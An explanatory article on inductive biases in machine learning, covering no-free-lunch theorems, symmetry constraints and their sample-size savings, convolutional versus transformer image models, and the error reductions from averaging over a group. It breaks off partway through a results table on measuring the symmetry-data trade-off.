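# How built-in invariances and inductive biases narrow what a learning system can learn

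## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

A machine-learning system receives examples, such as photographs labelled with the animal in each, and produces a function, which is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs not in the examples. Generalisation means giving the right outputs for those other inputs. The examples alone cannot ensure this, because many functions fit every example but give different outputs elsewhere. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of these functions over another. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness.

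Engineers build in some of these biases on purpose. A chemist knows that turning a molecule in space leaves its energy unchanged, and can design a model that, before any training, already predicts the same energy however the molecule is turned. Other biases are unintended side effects of how the system is built and trained. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) traces the biases of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, to the network's architecture and the learning algorithm (the optimizer, the training objective and any penalty terms).

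### Why examples alone never fix a function

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that learners need biases in his 1980 technical report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Gordon and desJardins, in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples.

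For example, a learner might have to learn a yes/no function on strings of ten bits. There are 2^10 = 1,024 such strings, and a function labels every one of them, so there are 2^1024 possible functions. If the learner has seen the correct labels of 1,023 strings, two functions still fit, and they differ only on the last string. If it has seen fewer labels, then for each unseen string, the functions that fit the data fall into pairs that differ only on that string, so exactly half of them give yes. A learner that only requires a function to fit the data therefore has no basis for choosing either answer. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) restates Mitchell's result that a learning algorithm without bias cannot do better than memorisation. The same review traces the problem to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed.

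### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert argued in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who trains a network and trusts it on new inputs is making an assumption about the physical universe. His later theorem, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is the best-known mathematical form of the problem. It concerns a learner's error rate on unseen inputs, averaged over every possible target function with equal weight. For yes/no labels, that average is 1/2 for every learner.

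Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to show why a learner needs an inductive bias. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner must predict which kinds taste good. After it has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the remaining two are possible. Any prediction for those two is fully right under one labelling, half right under two, and fully wrong under one.

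A strange consequence is that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation perform equally well on unseen inputs, averaged over all targets. Cross-validation is the routine practice of holding back some of the data and picking the algorithm that does best on it, while anti-cross-validation picks the algorithm that does worst.

This result depends mainly on equal weighting, which amounts to labelling each input by a separate toss of a fair coin, so past labels carry no information about the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 reconstruction by Rao and colleagues, which concluded that the uniform average describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well there. The result also depends on the scoring rule. Wolpert (1995) noted that the equivalence holds for zero-one loss, which counts each answer as right or wrong,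 but not for quadratic loss, which squares the distance between guess and truth. With coin-tossed labels of 0 and 1, always guessing 1/2 gives a quadratic loss of 1/4 each time, while guessing 0 or 1 gives an average loss of 1/2, so some learners do better than others under quadratic loss even when nothing can be learned.

Wolpert has since denied that he meant the uniform average to describe the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) treats it as a device for comparing algorithms, and attributes an algorithm's success to how closely it matches the distribution of problems it is used on. He answers the objection that the real world is plainly not uniform by arguing that this alone favours no particular algorithm, since the distribution may be skewed against one's preferred method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he has the burden of proof backwards.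 In their view, he must first justify supposing that learning problems come from any fixed distribution, and then justify weighting them uniformly.

Every learner needs a bias whichever side of that argument is right, because a weaker theorem establishes the need without relying on the averaging. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that for any learner, and any training set size below half the number of possible inputs, there is a task on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error of 1/8 or more. Some other learner solves the same task perfectly. For the ten-bit strings, the theorem covers every training set of up to 511 examples.

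Neither theorem rules out a good general-purpose learner in a world with structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue this using description length, the size of the shortest program that prints a given string. Almost no string has a description much shorter than itself. For example, the full table of answers for a function on ten bits is a string of 1,024 bits, and at most one such table in 2^99 has a description at least 100 bits shorter. The uniform average is therefore almost entirely over patternless targets, whereas real data sets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, reshaped them into images, fed them to networks designed for photographs, and still proved that the networks would generalise. One bias can evidently serve many of the tasks people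 care about, which is consistent with the theorems because the finding is only about those tasks.

A preference for short descriptions is still an assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that a free lunch exists once simpler targets get more weight, though its algorithms for all structured problems are computable only in the limit. The most ambitious version of the idea is Solomonoff induction, a scheme from 1964 that weighs all computable hypotheses together and that its advocates describe as universal. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is unconvinced that it is universal. The scheme assumes that the world produces computable patterns, which is already a restriction. And no predictor that a computer can run will learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, a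 bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half, and the predictor never converges on that sequence.

### Hard constraints and soft biases

The hypothesis class is the set of functions that a learner can represent. For a learner that fits y = ax + b, it is the set of straight lines. A hard constraint removes functions from the class, so the learner cannot learn them from any amount of data. The restriction to straight lines, for example, rules out every curve. A soft bias is a preference among functions in the class, which enough data can override.

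Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the soft kind with a polynomial of high order, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, trained to minimise

−log p(y | f) + Σⱼ γ^j wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The left-hand term measures how badly the curve fits the data. The sum penalises every coefficient, more heavily for higher powers of x. If the points lie on a line, the line is the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. If they follow a complicated curve, the higher powers improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, a plain fifteenth-order one and a fifteenth-order one with this penalty, on three problems of differing complexity and over a range of sample sizes. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the other two throughout.

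He concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, takes a similar view of large neural networks. It argues that soft constraints shape what these networks learn more than the outer limits on what they can represent. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) is more neutral, saying that hard constraints reduce overfitting (fitting accidents in the sample) but also narrow the range of functions the model can express.

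### Symmetries as constraints

Many of the constraints that engineers build in are symmetries, which mathematicians describe with groups. A group is a set of reversible transformations that can be combined, such as all rotations of an object or all reorderings of ten bits. If a group G is finite, |G| is the number of its members, which for the reorderings is 10! = 3,628,800. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can reach from it. For example, the orbit of a ten-bit string with three ones under reordering is the set of all 120 ten-bit strings with three ones.

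A function is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. For example, the number of ones in a string stays the same when the string is reordered. A function is equivariant if its output transforms correspondingly with its input. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Similarly, for a function that swaps the 0s and 1s in a string, reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

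A designer can write a symmetry into the architecture or use one of two other common methods, data augmentation and orbit averaging. Data augmentation trains the model on transformed copies of the data so that it learns the symmetry, for instance by adding shuffled versions of each labelled string under the same label. This is a soft bias, because the model can still break the symmetry on strings outside the training set. Orbit averaging runs a model on all transformed copies of an input and averages the outputs. Shuffling a string beforehand only changes the order in which the same outputs are averaged, so the result is exactly invariant whatever model is used. Orbit averaging is therefore a hard constraint, but it can require up to |G| runs for one answer.

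### Ten bits, worked through

A learner without bias needs the labels of all 1,024 strings to determine the target. If the designer knows that the order of the bits does not matter, the label can depend only on how many ones the string contains, from 0 to 10. The strings then fall into 11 orbits, one for each possible number of ones, and only 2^11 = 2,048 of the 2^1024 functions remain. Eleven labels, one from each orbit, are enough to determine the target.

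Training examples usually arrive at random, and for that case Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a standard guarantee. It assumes that the target belongs to the hypothesis class H, and that training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. The learner may return any function in H that fits all m examples. Call a function bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ gives

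m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 10% error at 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The class of 2,048 functions has ln|H| ≈ 7.62, and ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so 107 random examples suffice. For the class of all functions, ln|H| is about 709.8 and the bound rises to 7,128. This is more than the number of strings, which is possible because random draws can repeat. Both bounds hold even for the worst possible distribution. If every string is equally likely and the learner guesses at random when it cannot infer the answer, the average error falls to about 10% after ten random examples with the symmetry, and after roughly 1,650 without it.

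If the assumption that order doesn't matter is wrong, the learner cannot learn the target exactly. Suppose the target is "the first bit is 1". The string 1000000000 should get yes and the string 0000000001 should get no, but one is a reordering of the other, so every function left in the class gives them the same label. With all strings equally likely, the best order-blind substitute is a majority vote of the bits, which is wrong on 38% of strings no matter how much data or training the learner gets. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the approximation error, which comes from the choice of class, and separate it from the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned of the same failure, in which a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, in an unsuitable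 fixed language. Their remedy was a program that extends its own language. In the ten-bit example, the mistake can be detected once a sample contains both of those strings, because no function in the class fits it.

A soft version of the assumption avoids the trap with few extra examples. It spreads half of a unit of weight evenly over the 2,048 order-blind functions and the other half over all 2^1024 functions, and the learner returns the heaviest function that fits the examples. The proof above still works with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|, where P(h) is the weight of the function h. The same term appears in the bounds Wilson relies on. An order-blind target now takes 114 random examples instead of 107, and this small increase is a good argument for Wilson's position. The guarantee for "the first bit is 1" takes 7,135 examples, which is a lot, but the learner can again learn that function.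 These figures assume that the learner finds the heaviest fitting function, which is easy to arrange on ten bits but which nobody can promise for a large network in training.

Whether the symmetry is a hard constraint or a soft preference, it leaves many functions to choose from. Majority gives yes when more than five bits are ones, and parity gives yes when the number of ones is odd. Both ignore order, so both satisfy the symmetry. They agree on strings with 0, 2, 4, 7 or 9 ones, so if the training set covers those five counts and no others, both fit it, as do 62 other order-blind functions. On a string with five ones, majority gives no and parity gives yes. Averaged over all 2,048 order-blind targets, any learner is still wrong half the time on the counts it has not seen. This is the no-free-lunch theorem applied to eleven orbits instead of 1,024 strings. The learner needs a further bias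 to choose between majority and parity, and in a neural network that bias would usually favour majority, since parity is known to be hard for such networks to learn.

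## Convolutional networks and shifted images

A convolutional neural network processes images and similar data using two built-in assumptions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each output of a layer depends only on a small patch of neighbouring pixels. Weight sharing means that the layer applies the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to every patch. Both assumptions suit photographs, where an edge or a whisker covers a few neighbouring pixels and looks much the same wherever it appears.

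A feature map is a grid of numbers that show how strongly some pattern is present at each position in an image. A layer that turns a grey 32 by 32 image into a feature map of the same size has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. If the layer is fully connected, every output is a weighted sum of all 1,024 pixels, so the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A locally connected layer computes each output from only the 3 by 3 patch around it, which leaves 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 weights. A convolutional layer uses the same nine weights, called a filter, for every patch, so it has only nine weights. Real convolutional layers apply many filters and produce one feature map, or channel, for each.

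Both restrictions hold whatever values the layer's nine weights take. An output cannot depend on a pixel ten places away, and the layer cannot detect one pattern on the left of the image and a different one on the right.

A whole network can be much less constrained than its layers. Two stacked layers with 3 by 3 filters relate pixels across a 5 by 5 patch, and shrinking the feature maps between layers makes that patch grow faster. Wang and Wu (2024) prove in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* that a convolutional network can approximate any continuous function of its input if it halves its feature maps at every layer and adds channels to hold the displaced information. Locality and weight sharing together are therefore a soft bias for such a network. The depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, though the last layer may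 need very many channels.

### Why a shifted input gives a shifted output

Write f(y) for the pixel at position y and ψ for the filter. The output at position x is the sum over y of f(y)ψ(y − x), which amounts to laying the filter over the image at x, multiplying and adding up. Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, then substitute y + t for y:

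Σ f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)).

The right-hand side is the original output at x − t, so shifting the image by t also shifts the feature map by t. The layer is therefore equivariant to shifts. The proof requires the same ψ at every x, so a locally connected layer lacks this property. If the network ends by summing the feature map over all positions, the result is invariant to shifts.

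Real networks have this property only roughly. Image borders alone make ordinary convolutional networks only approximately equivariant, as Behboodi and Cesa (2024) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*. Pooling with a stride causes a larger departure. It shrinks a feature map by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each successive pair. In the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, the pairs have maxima 0 1 0 0, which sum to 1. If the row shifts one place to the right, the maxima are 0 1 1 0, which sum to 2. If it shifts two places, they are 0 0 1 0, which is the first result shifted by one place. Cohen and Welling state the general rule that a stride of 2 preserves equivariance only to shifts by multiples of 2 pixels. A network that halves its feature maps five times therefore has an exact guarantee only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

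### How many examples convolution saves

Having nine weights instead of a million does not by itself prove that a network needs fewer examples. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as a convolutional one if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat the filter's nine values. Its hypothesis class therefore contains the convolutional functions, and some training algorithm could find them from just as few examples. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a gap in the number of examples needed by considering the training algorithms used in practice.

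An image with d pixels is a point in a d-dimensional space. Rotating that space, unlike turning the picture, replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of all the pixels, and the result usually looks like noise. A fully connected network learns equally well from the mixed images. Its first layer computes products w·x of weights and pixels, which stay the same if both rotate together. Random starting weights from a Gaussian distribution favour no direction. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time, and each adjustment rotates with the data. So a network trained and tested on rotated images makes the same predictions, up to random variation, as one trained and tested on the originals.

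This symmetry in the learner can increase the number of examples it needs. If the network can learn a target from n examples, it can also learn every rotated version of that target from n examples, provided that rotation leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The n examples must be enough to distinguish one version from all the others. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, and Li and colleagues give a target for which the number of examples needed grows as d². The target is whether the sum of the squares of the first half of the input coordinates is greater than that of the second half. A small convolutional network can learn it from a number of examples that does not grow with d.

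In the simplest example, every input has d pixels, all blank except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. A learner with the rotation symmetry can compare a new input with the training inputs only through their inner products. If the new input's lit pixel was blank in all the training inputs, those products are all zero whatever its sign, so the learner has to guess. With fewer than d/2 training examples, it errs at least a quarter of the time. A convolutional network with a one-pixel filter and a sum over positions can learn the rule from a single example.

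Wang and Wu measured locality and weight sharing separately, with 4d independent Gaussian inputs and the target

h(x) = (1/d) · Σᵢ (x²₂ᵢ₋₁ − x²₂ᵢ) · Σᵢ (x²₂d₊₂ᵢ₋₁ − x²₂d₊₂ᵢ),

where i runs from 1 to d in both sums and the output is capped at a constant. The target compares neighbours and makes the same comparison in every pair, so it fits both assumptions. A fully connected network trained by SGD needs at least on the order of d² examples. A locally connected network needs at least on the order of d, whether it is trained by SGD or by Adam, a popular variant. It has separate weights for each pair of inputs, so its training treats the data alike if the two members of any pair swap places. With 2d pairs, it must in effect learn 2^(2d) versions of the target. Weight sharing removes this symmetry too, and about log² d examples are then enough.

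That last figure applies to the convolutional network that minimises the training error plus a penalty on large weights, and Wang and Wu do not prove that SGD finds this network. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, avoid the problem by analysing a form of gradient descent. They also object that the earlier tasks look nothing like pictures, in which an object can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background. In their task, the input has k patches of d pixels each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern or its negative, the rest is noise, and the label says which of the two is present. A fully connected network needs more training examples by a factor of k because the patch locations are not built into it, and by another factor of k because it must learn the pattern separately in each patch. A locally connected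 network avoids the first increase, and a convolutional network avoids both.

| Network | Weights in the 32 by 32 layer | Examples needed, Wang and Wu | Examples needed, Lahoti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | at least d² | at least k²d |
| Locally connected | 9,216 | at least d; about d suffice | at least kd; about k(k + d) suffice |
| Convolutional | 9 | about log² d suffice | about k + d suffice |

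The table leaves out constants, noise levels and smaller logarithmic factors, so the ratios between its figures are more informative than the figures themselves. d is a quarter of the input size for Wang and Wu but the size of one patch for Lahoti and colleagues. For a 32 by 32 image cut into 4 by 4 patches, k is 64 and d is 16, so the last column gives 65,536 for the fully connected network, at least 1,024 for the locally connected one and 80 for the convolutional one.

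Behboodi and Cesa prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, some ways of sharing weights that respect no symmetry have error guarantees similar to those of convolution. Part of convolution's benefit may therefore come from having fewer independent weights rather than from shift symmetry. They also find that local filters improve the guarantee further but somewhat limit what the network can express.

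### Adding rotations

An ordinary convolutional layer is not equivariant to rotation. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, a filter for vertical edges stops responding to edges that it used to detect. A network can learn a second filter for horizontal edges, but it has to learn it from data. Cohen and Welling's group convolution instead applies every filter in all four orientations. Where the ordinary layer computes one number for each shift of the filter, the new layer computes one for each combination g of a shift and a quarter-turn:

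(f ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

The layer produces four feature maps per filter. When the image turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the four maps change places in a cycle. Later layers combine all four, so they can detect a pattern such as a vertical stroke next to a horizontal one in any overall orientation.

Cohen and Welling tested this on 62,000 handwritten digits at random angles, using 12,000 for training and model selection and 50,000 for testing. A conventional seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. The version with group convolutions had about the same number of weights and misclassified 2.28%, against 3.98% for the best earlier method. A third version misclassified 3.21%. It took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, which made each feature invariant to rotation immediately. Invariance that comes too early discards the relative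 orientation of the strokes, which a network needs to tell one arrangement from another. *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reports reproducing Cohen and Welling's results.

Building in finer rotations reduces error further, up to a point. In *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019), a stronger conventional network has an error of 2.87% on rotated digits. With 4, 12 and 16 rotations built in, the error is 1.02%, 0.80% and 0.82% respectively. On upright digits, which lack this rotational symmetry, the four-rotation network does no better than the conventional one, with an error of 0.99% compared with 0.91%.

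Cohen and Welling also used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles that mostly appear upright. Building quarter-turns and reflections into a 44-layer network cut its error from 9.45% to 6.46%, even though whole pictures lack these symmetries. A likely reason is that edges and textures occur in every orientation, even in pictures of upright objects. When the training data included mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the error was 5.61% for the conventional network and 4.94% for the one with built-in symmetry. This data augmentation removed most of the advantage, probably because the conventional network learned from the copies part of what was built into the other.

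The method has to list every transformation in the group, so it suits four rotations better than the continuous rotations of a molecule.

### Vision transformers

In 2020 a network with fewer built-in assumptions outperformed the best convolutional networks, although the results so far favour building in more. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture designed for text, to images by cutting them into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and using the patches in place of words. In attention, the transformer's central operation, each patch receives a weighted sum of information from all patches, near or far, with weights that the network computes from their contents. The vision transformer shares weights across patches, but it starts with no information about which patches are neighbours and must learn this through a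 vector that it attaches to each position.

Whether transformers or convolutional networks did better depended on the amount of pretraining data. The researchers first trained the networks on a large general collection of images, a step called pretraining, and then tested them on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. With pretraining on ImageNet's own 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. On a 9-million-image sample of JFT, an in-house Google collection, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that required similar computation, but on samples of 90 million or more it did better. After pretraining on all 303 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, while a large ResNet pretrained on the same collection reached 87.54% and took about four times as much computing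 time. In a controlled comparison, transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets for equal performance.

The trained transformers had also learned some of what convolution builds in. They gave neighbouring patches similar position vectors, and parts of their early layers attended only to nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

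If the assumptions behind convolution held exactly for photographs, extra data should have let the transformer catch up with the ResNets but not overtake them. One explanation for the overtaking is approximation error, because position carries some information in photographs, where the sky is usually at the top. Another is that the ResNets were weaker designs for reasons unrelated to convolution, and later work supports this explanation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) modernised the convolutional design and matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size, including after pretraining on a larger set of images. Swin Transformers partly return to locality, since they compute attention within small windows. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 90.88% on ImageNet, above the 90.45% of the strongest pure transformer in its comparison.

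The most direct test at equal compute is *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023), in which Google DeepMind researchers pretrained NFNets, a purely convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. The largest network took roughly 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips and reached 90.3% on ImageNet, or 90.4% with a change to the final training stage. Smith and colleagues estimate that two transformers with published accuracies of 90.2% and 90.3% would take 120,000 and 130,000 core hours on the same chips, and that one with 90.45% would take 280,000. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because other teams trained the transformers on a slightly different collection of images and the NFNets were designed to run fast on that chip.

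Smith and colleagues say that their NFNet result "reinforces the bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. People often cite the vision transformer as an example. The NFNet result supports a weaker version of the lesson, in which data and compute matter most and any sensibly designed network is good enough. On that reading, convolution's assumptions help a network learn from scarce data and do little harm when data is plentiful.

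The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) takes the stronger view that "scalability trumps inductive biases". It argues that convolutional networks can adopt most of the transformers' improvements only by using more computation, and that recent Nvidia chips have widened the gap. The dispute is partly about hardware, since the NFNets also owed some of their efficiency to the chip they ran on. The NFNet comparison dates from October 2023 and rests on ImageNet accuracy, so it cannot establish which architecture is ahead in 2026. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers can use similar components to process images, text and other kinds of data in one model, an advantage that ImageNet does not measure.

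## How much data a known symmetry saves

The proofs about convolution each concerned a particular network and target, but a more general estimate covers any finite group of transformations. If the labels have the symmetry, building it into the model divides the number of examples needed by up to |G|, the number of transformations in the group. The estimate comes from a short calculation about averaging noisy labels.

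### Where the factor |G| comes from

Suppose there are K possible inputs, all equally likely, and each label is the true value plus random noise with variance σ². A learner that assumes nothing about how the inputs are related has to estimate each value separately, by taking the mean of the labels it has seen for that input. With n examples, each input appears about n/K times. The mean of n/K labels has variance σ² ÷ (n/K), so the expected squared error is about

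σ²K/n.

Now suppose that the labels are constant on orbits and that every orbit has |G| members. The learner can pool all the labels from an orbit. There are K/|G| orbits, each with about n|G|/K labels, so the error falls to about

σ²K/(|G|n).

The first learner would reach this error with |G| times as many examples. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) credit a 2015 paper by Mroueh and colleagues with an intuitive argument for the case of finite sets of inputs.

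A known symmetry group G reduces the data needed by at most a factor of |G|, because an orbit cannot have more members than the group. It can have fewer, since different transformations may turn an input into the same result. For example, ten bits can be reordered in 3,628,800 ways, but the 1,024 possible strings fall into only 11 orbits. With noisy labels and enough examples for every string to appear repeatedly, using the symmetry lowers the error from about 1,024σ²/n to about 11σ²/n. This is a factor of about 93, far less than the 3.6 million reorderings in the group.

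Linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results, show a similar saving. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2026), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, give the expected error of an ordinary least-squares fit with d weights, n examples and Gaussian inputs as σ²d/(n − d − 1), for n above d + 1. Suppose the input is a picture of 10 by 10 pixels and quarter-turns leave the target unchanged. The turns move each pixel among four positions, so the 100 pixels form 25 sets of four. The pixels in a set must share a weight, which reduces d from 100 to 25. With 10,000 examples, the error falls by a factor of 4.03, close to |G| = 4. With 200 examples, it falls from 1.01σ² to 0.14σ², a factor of seven, because 200 examples barely determine 100 separate weights.

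### Kernel regression and continuous groups

Real inputs seldom come from a short list, so a learner may never see the same one twice and has to predict from similar inputs. This works only if the target varies smoothly. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method of this kind, predicts a value as a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, with a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. To build in a symmetry, the designer uses a similarity measure that treats all members of an orbit alike.

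Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated the saving. They assume that the inputs lie on a compact manifold M, which is a smooth, bounded space such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. The target is invariant to the group G and has square-integrable derivatives up to order s. The expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then at most a constant times

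(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + d/2)).

Here M/G is the space of orbits (each orbit counts as a single point), vol(M/G) is its volume, and d is its dimension. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can beat this rate on every such target by more than a constant factor.

For a finite group whose elements each act differently, the volume of the orbit space is vol(M)/|G|. The formula then depends on n and |G| only through their product, so each example is worth |G| examples. This is because symmetry leaves fewer coefficients to estimate. A smooth function on a circle, for example, is a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on around it. If the function has four-fold rotation symmetry, only waves whose number of repeats is a multiple of four can appear, which leaves a quarter as many coefficients. The error falls by a factor smaller than |G| because the exponent is below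 1. With s = 2 and d = 2, four-fold symmetry reduces the error by a factor of 4^(2/3), about 2.5.

A continuous group, such as all rotations about an axis, has infinitely many members but still gives a finite saving. Its orbits are curves or surfaces, and shrinking each one to a point lowers the dimension of the space. At best, d falls from the dimension of M to the dimension of M minus that of G. For example, a function on a globe might depend only on latitude. The globe's surface has dimension 2 and the group of rotations about the poles has dimension 1, so d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 18 times as many examples, compared with 32 times without the symmetry. The advantage therefore grows as the required accuracy rises, whereas using a finite group is equivalent to multiplying the number of examples by a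 fixed factor.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider their theorem relevant to neural networks because some networks behave like kernel methods in certain regimes. The guarantees proved directly for deep networks are looser. Sannai, Imaizumi and Kawano (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds of Group Invariant / Equivariant Deep Networks*, bound the gap between training and test error for networks that ignore the order of p input values. With m examples, the main term is on the order of 1/√(p! · m^(2/p)), while the usual bound is on the order of 1/√m. For ten values, p! is 3,628,800, and if the constants are equal, the new term is smaller up to about 160 million examples. Beyond that, the usual bound is smaller because it shrinks faster with m. Behboodi and Cesa (2022), in *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, call this dependence on sample size suboptimal. Their own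 bound generally falls as the group gets larger, but they warn that a larger group also reduces what the network can express if the network cannot grow at the same time.

Elesedy and Zaidi object that earlier bounds of this kind are only upper bounds on the error. A smaller upper bound for invariant networks does not prove that they make fewer errors, because ordinary networks might learn nearly invariant functions anyway.

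### Why averaging a finished model does not hurt

Elesedy and Zaidi show that a benefit is certain under three conditions: the target is invariant, the members of an orbit are equally likely, and squared error is the measure. Let f be any trained predictor, f̄ its average over the group, and h the target. Write a = f − f̄ for the part that averaging removes. Then

E(f − h)² = E(f̄ − h)² + E a² + 2E[(f̄ − h)a].

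On any orbit, f̄ and h are constant and a averages to zero, so the last term is zero if all members of the orbit are equally likely. Averaging then lowers the expected squared error by exactly E a², so it helps every predictor that was not already invariant, including nonlinear ones.

Suppose an orbit has two members, the target is 1 on both, and the predictor outputs 0.5 and 1.1. If both members are equally likely, its mean squared error is (0.25 + 0.01)/2 = 0.13. Averaging the outputs gives 0.8 on both members and reduces the error to 0.04. The reduction of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the distance between each original output and the average. But if the second member turns up 95% of the time, the original predictor's expected error is 0.022, and averaging raises it to 0.04.

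Averaging a trained model over the symmetry reduces the error less than building the symmetry in from the start. In the example with 100 pixels and 200 examples, averaging cuts the error by exactly a factor of four, from 1.01σ² to 0.25σ². The model with the symmetry built in, which has 25 shared weights, reaches 0.14σ².

Averaging also requires repeated runs of the model for each answer. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, prove that under standard conditions the number of runs averaging requires is proportional to |G| for exact invariance and to log |G| for approximate invariance. Approximate here means that averaging shrinks the squared asymmetry of every function in a class to a chosen fraction. In their illustration with a group of 100 rotations, averaging over five random ones makes a lopsided function nearly round.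 For the reorderings of ten bits, log |G| is about 15. These results apply to averages that use the same transformations for every input. A model that first sorts the bits is exactly invariant with a single run, because sorting turns all members of an orbit into the same string.

### An attempt to measure the factor

Experiments are needed to establish whether the factor |G| applies to ordinary neural networks. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, says that researchers cite the factor more often than they measure it, and tests it on a task whose symmetry is known exactly. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and a point at angle θ is labeled 1 if cos(nθ) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The labels therefore alternate around the ring in 2n equal sectors and stay the same under a rotation by 1/n of a full turn, so the symmetry group has n members. Adly varied n from 1 to 12, with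 5% label noise.

Five families of models used the same small network with 1,185 parameters. The first had the symmetry built in by averaging the network's outputs over all n rotated copies of an input. The second, a control, did the same with rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle. The other three ran on a single input at test time. One of these had no constraint, one penalized large weights, and one trained on rotated copies. For each family, Adly recorded the smallest training set with which at least three of five training runs reached 80% accuracy.

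| Model | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 6 | n = 8 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built in | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| No constraint | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Wrong rotation | 50 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 6,400 | not reached |
| Weight penalty | 50 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 800 | not reached | not reached |
| Rotated copies in training only | 50 | 200 | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |

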